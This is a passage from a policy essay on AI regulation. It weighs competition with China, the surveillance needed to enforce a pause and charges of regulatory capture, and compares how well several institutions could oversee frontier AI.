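Opponents of regulation argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and widening access to legal and medical expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice some of these gains and give ground to China in the AI race. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sets out this argument, although it reports broad support for binding oversight. A US Treasury official made the point about China in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

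The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Reporting accidents takes a developer almost no time. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a lead of only a few months, and if it applied to every generation of models, Chinese developers would gain a little each time. An agreement with China would remove the problem, and CFR's respondents thought this was the most likely route to binding international rules. But CNA (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One reason may be that inspectors can count missiles but may struggle to tell a forbidden training run from other heavy use of computers.

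Enforcement could also do harm. At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His claim seems overstated for today's largest training runs, which need huge data centres that are hard to hide. But it becomes more plausible over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites.

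David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. An established company can benefit from expensive safety requirements if it can afford them and new competitors cannot. Similarly, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether Amodei's September call was about safety or a strategic retreat.

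The charge deserves attention because Anthropic would help design rules for its rivals. But capture can also make rules too weak. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates objected that it demanded too little. CFR's experts also listed capture among their main concerns, fearing that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Having no rules would not remove that danger. A better safeguard is for people who are not paid by the companies to write the requirements and check compliance. Governments can arrange this only if they have enough expert staff of their own.

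### Each institution judged by the four parts

| Institution | Knowledge of current systems | Legal power | Staff and tools | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Moderate: it can demand documents and test models | Strong | Weak: late standards and national authorities | Slow: over four years from proposal to rules for general-purpose models |
| US federal government | Moderate: subpoenas, some testing, and what companies volunteer | Narrow: no law on frontier AI | Mixed: established agencies, but no regulator for frontier AI | Agencies took months; Congress has not acted |
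| US states and courts | Limited, mostly to what companies report and lawsuits reveal | Moderate, and mostly after harm | Limited | Under nine months for California's law; lawsuits are slower |
| STOC | Good in its own field | Complete over its own programme | Strained | Fast: one yearly cycle |
| AI companies | Best, but incomplete | Complete over their own models, none over rivals' | Best | Days or weeks |

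None of them is strong in all four parts. OpenAI and STOC were the fastest, but they were changing their own rules and needed nobody's permission. The FTC was using a power it had held for decades. The EU and Congress have to balance many interests before they can bind anyone, and much of that delay comes from the need for democratic consent. Lawmakers can still save time by passing a general law in advance and leaving details such as compute thresholds to a regulator who can change them quickly, as the AI Act partly does. This works only if the regulator has people who understand the systems, so the EU's most urgent need is now probably staff and standards rather than more legal power.

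US agencies, by contrast, can learn a good deal about the companies, most of which are American, but none has clear authority to delay a dangerous model. If an agency concluded that a training run should stop, it would probably have to rely on a request, as the National Security Agency reportedly did over cryptography.

Institutions everywhere know too little about what AI can do. Stanford HAI reports that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure and manage them, and many of METR's tests are already too easy for the best models. Governments therefore depend heavily on AI companies to tell them what new models can do, and the companies themselves sometimes find out late.
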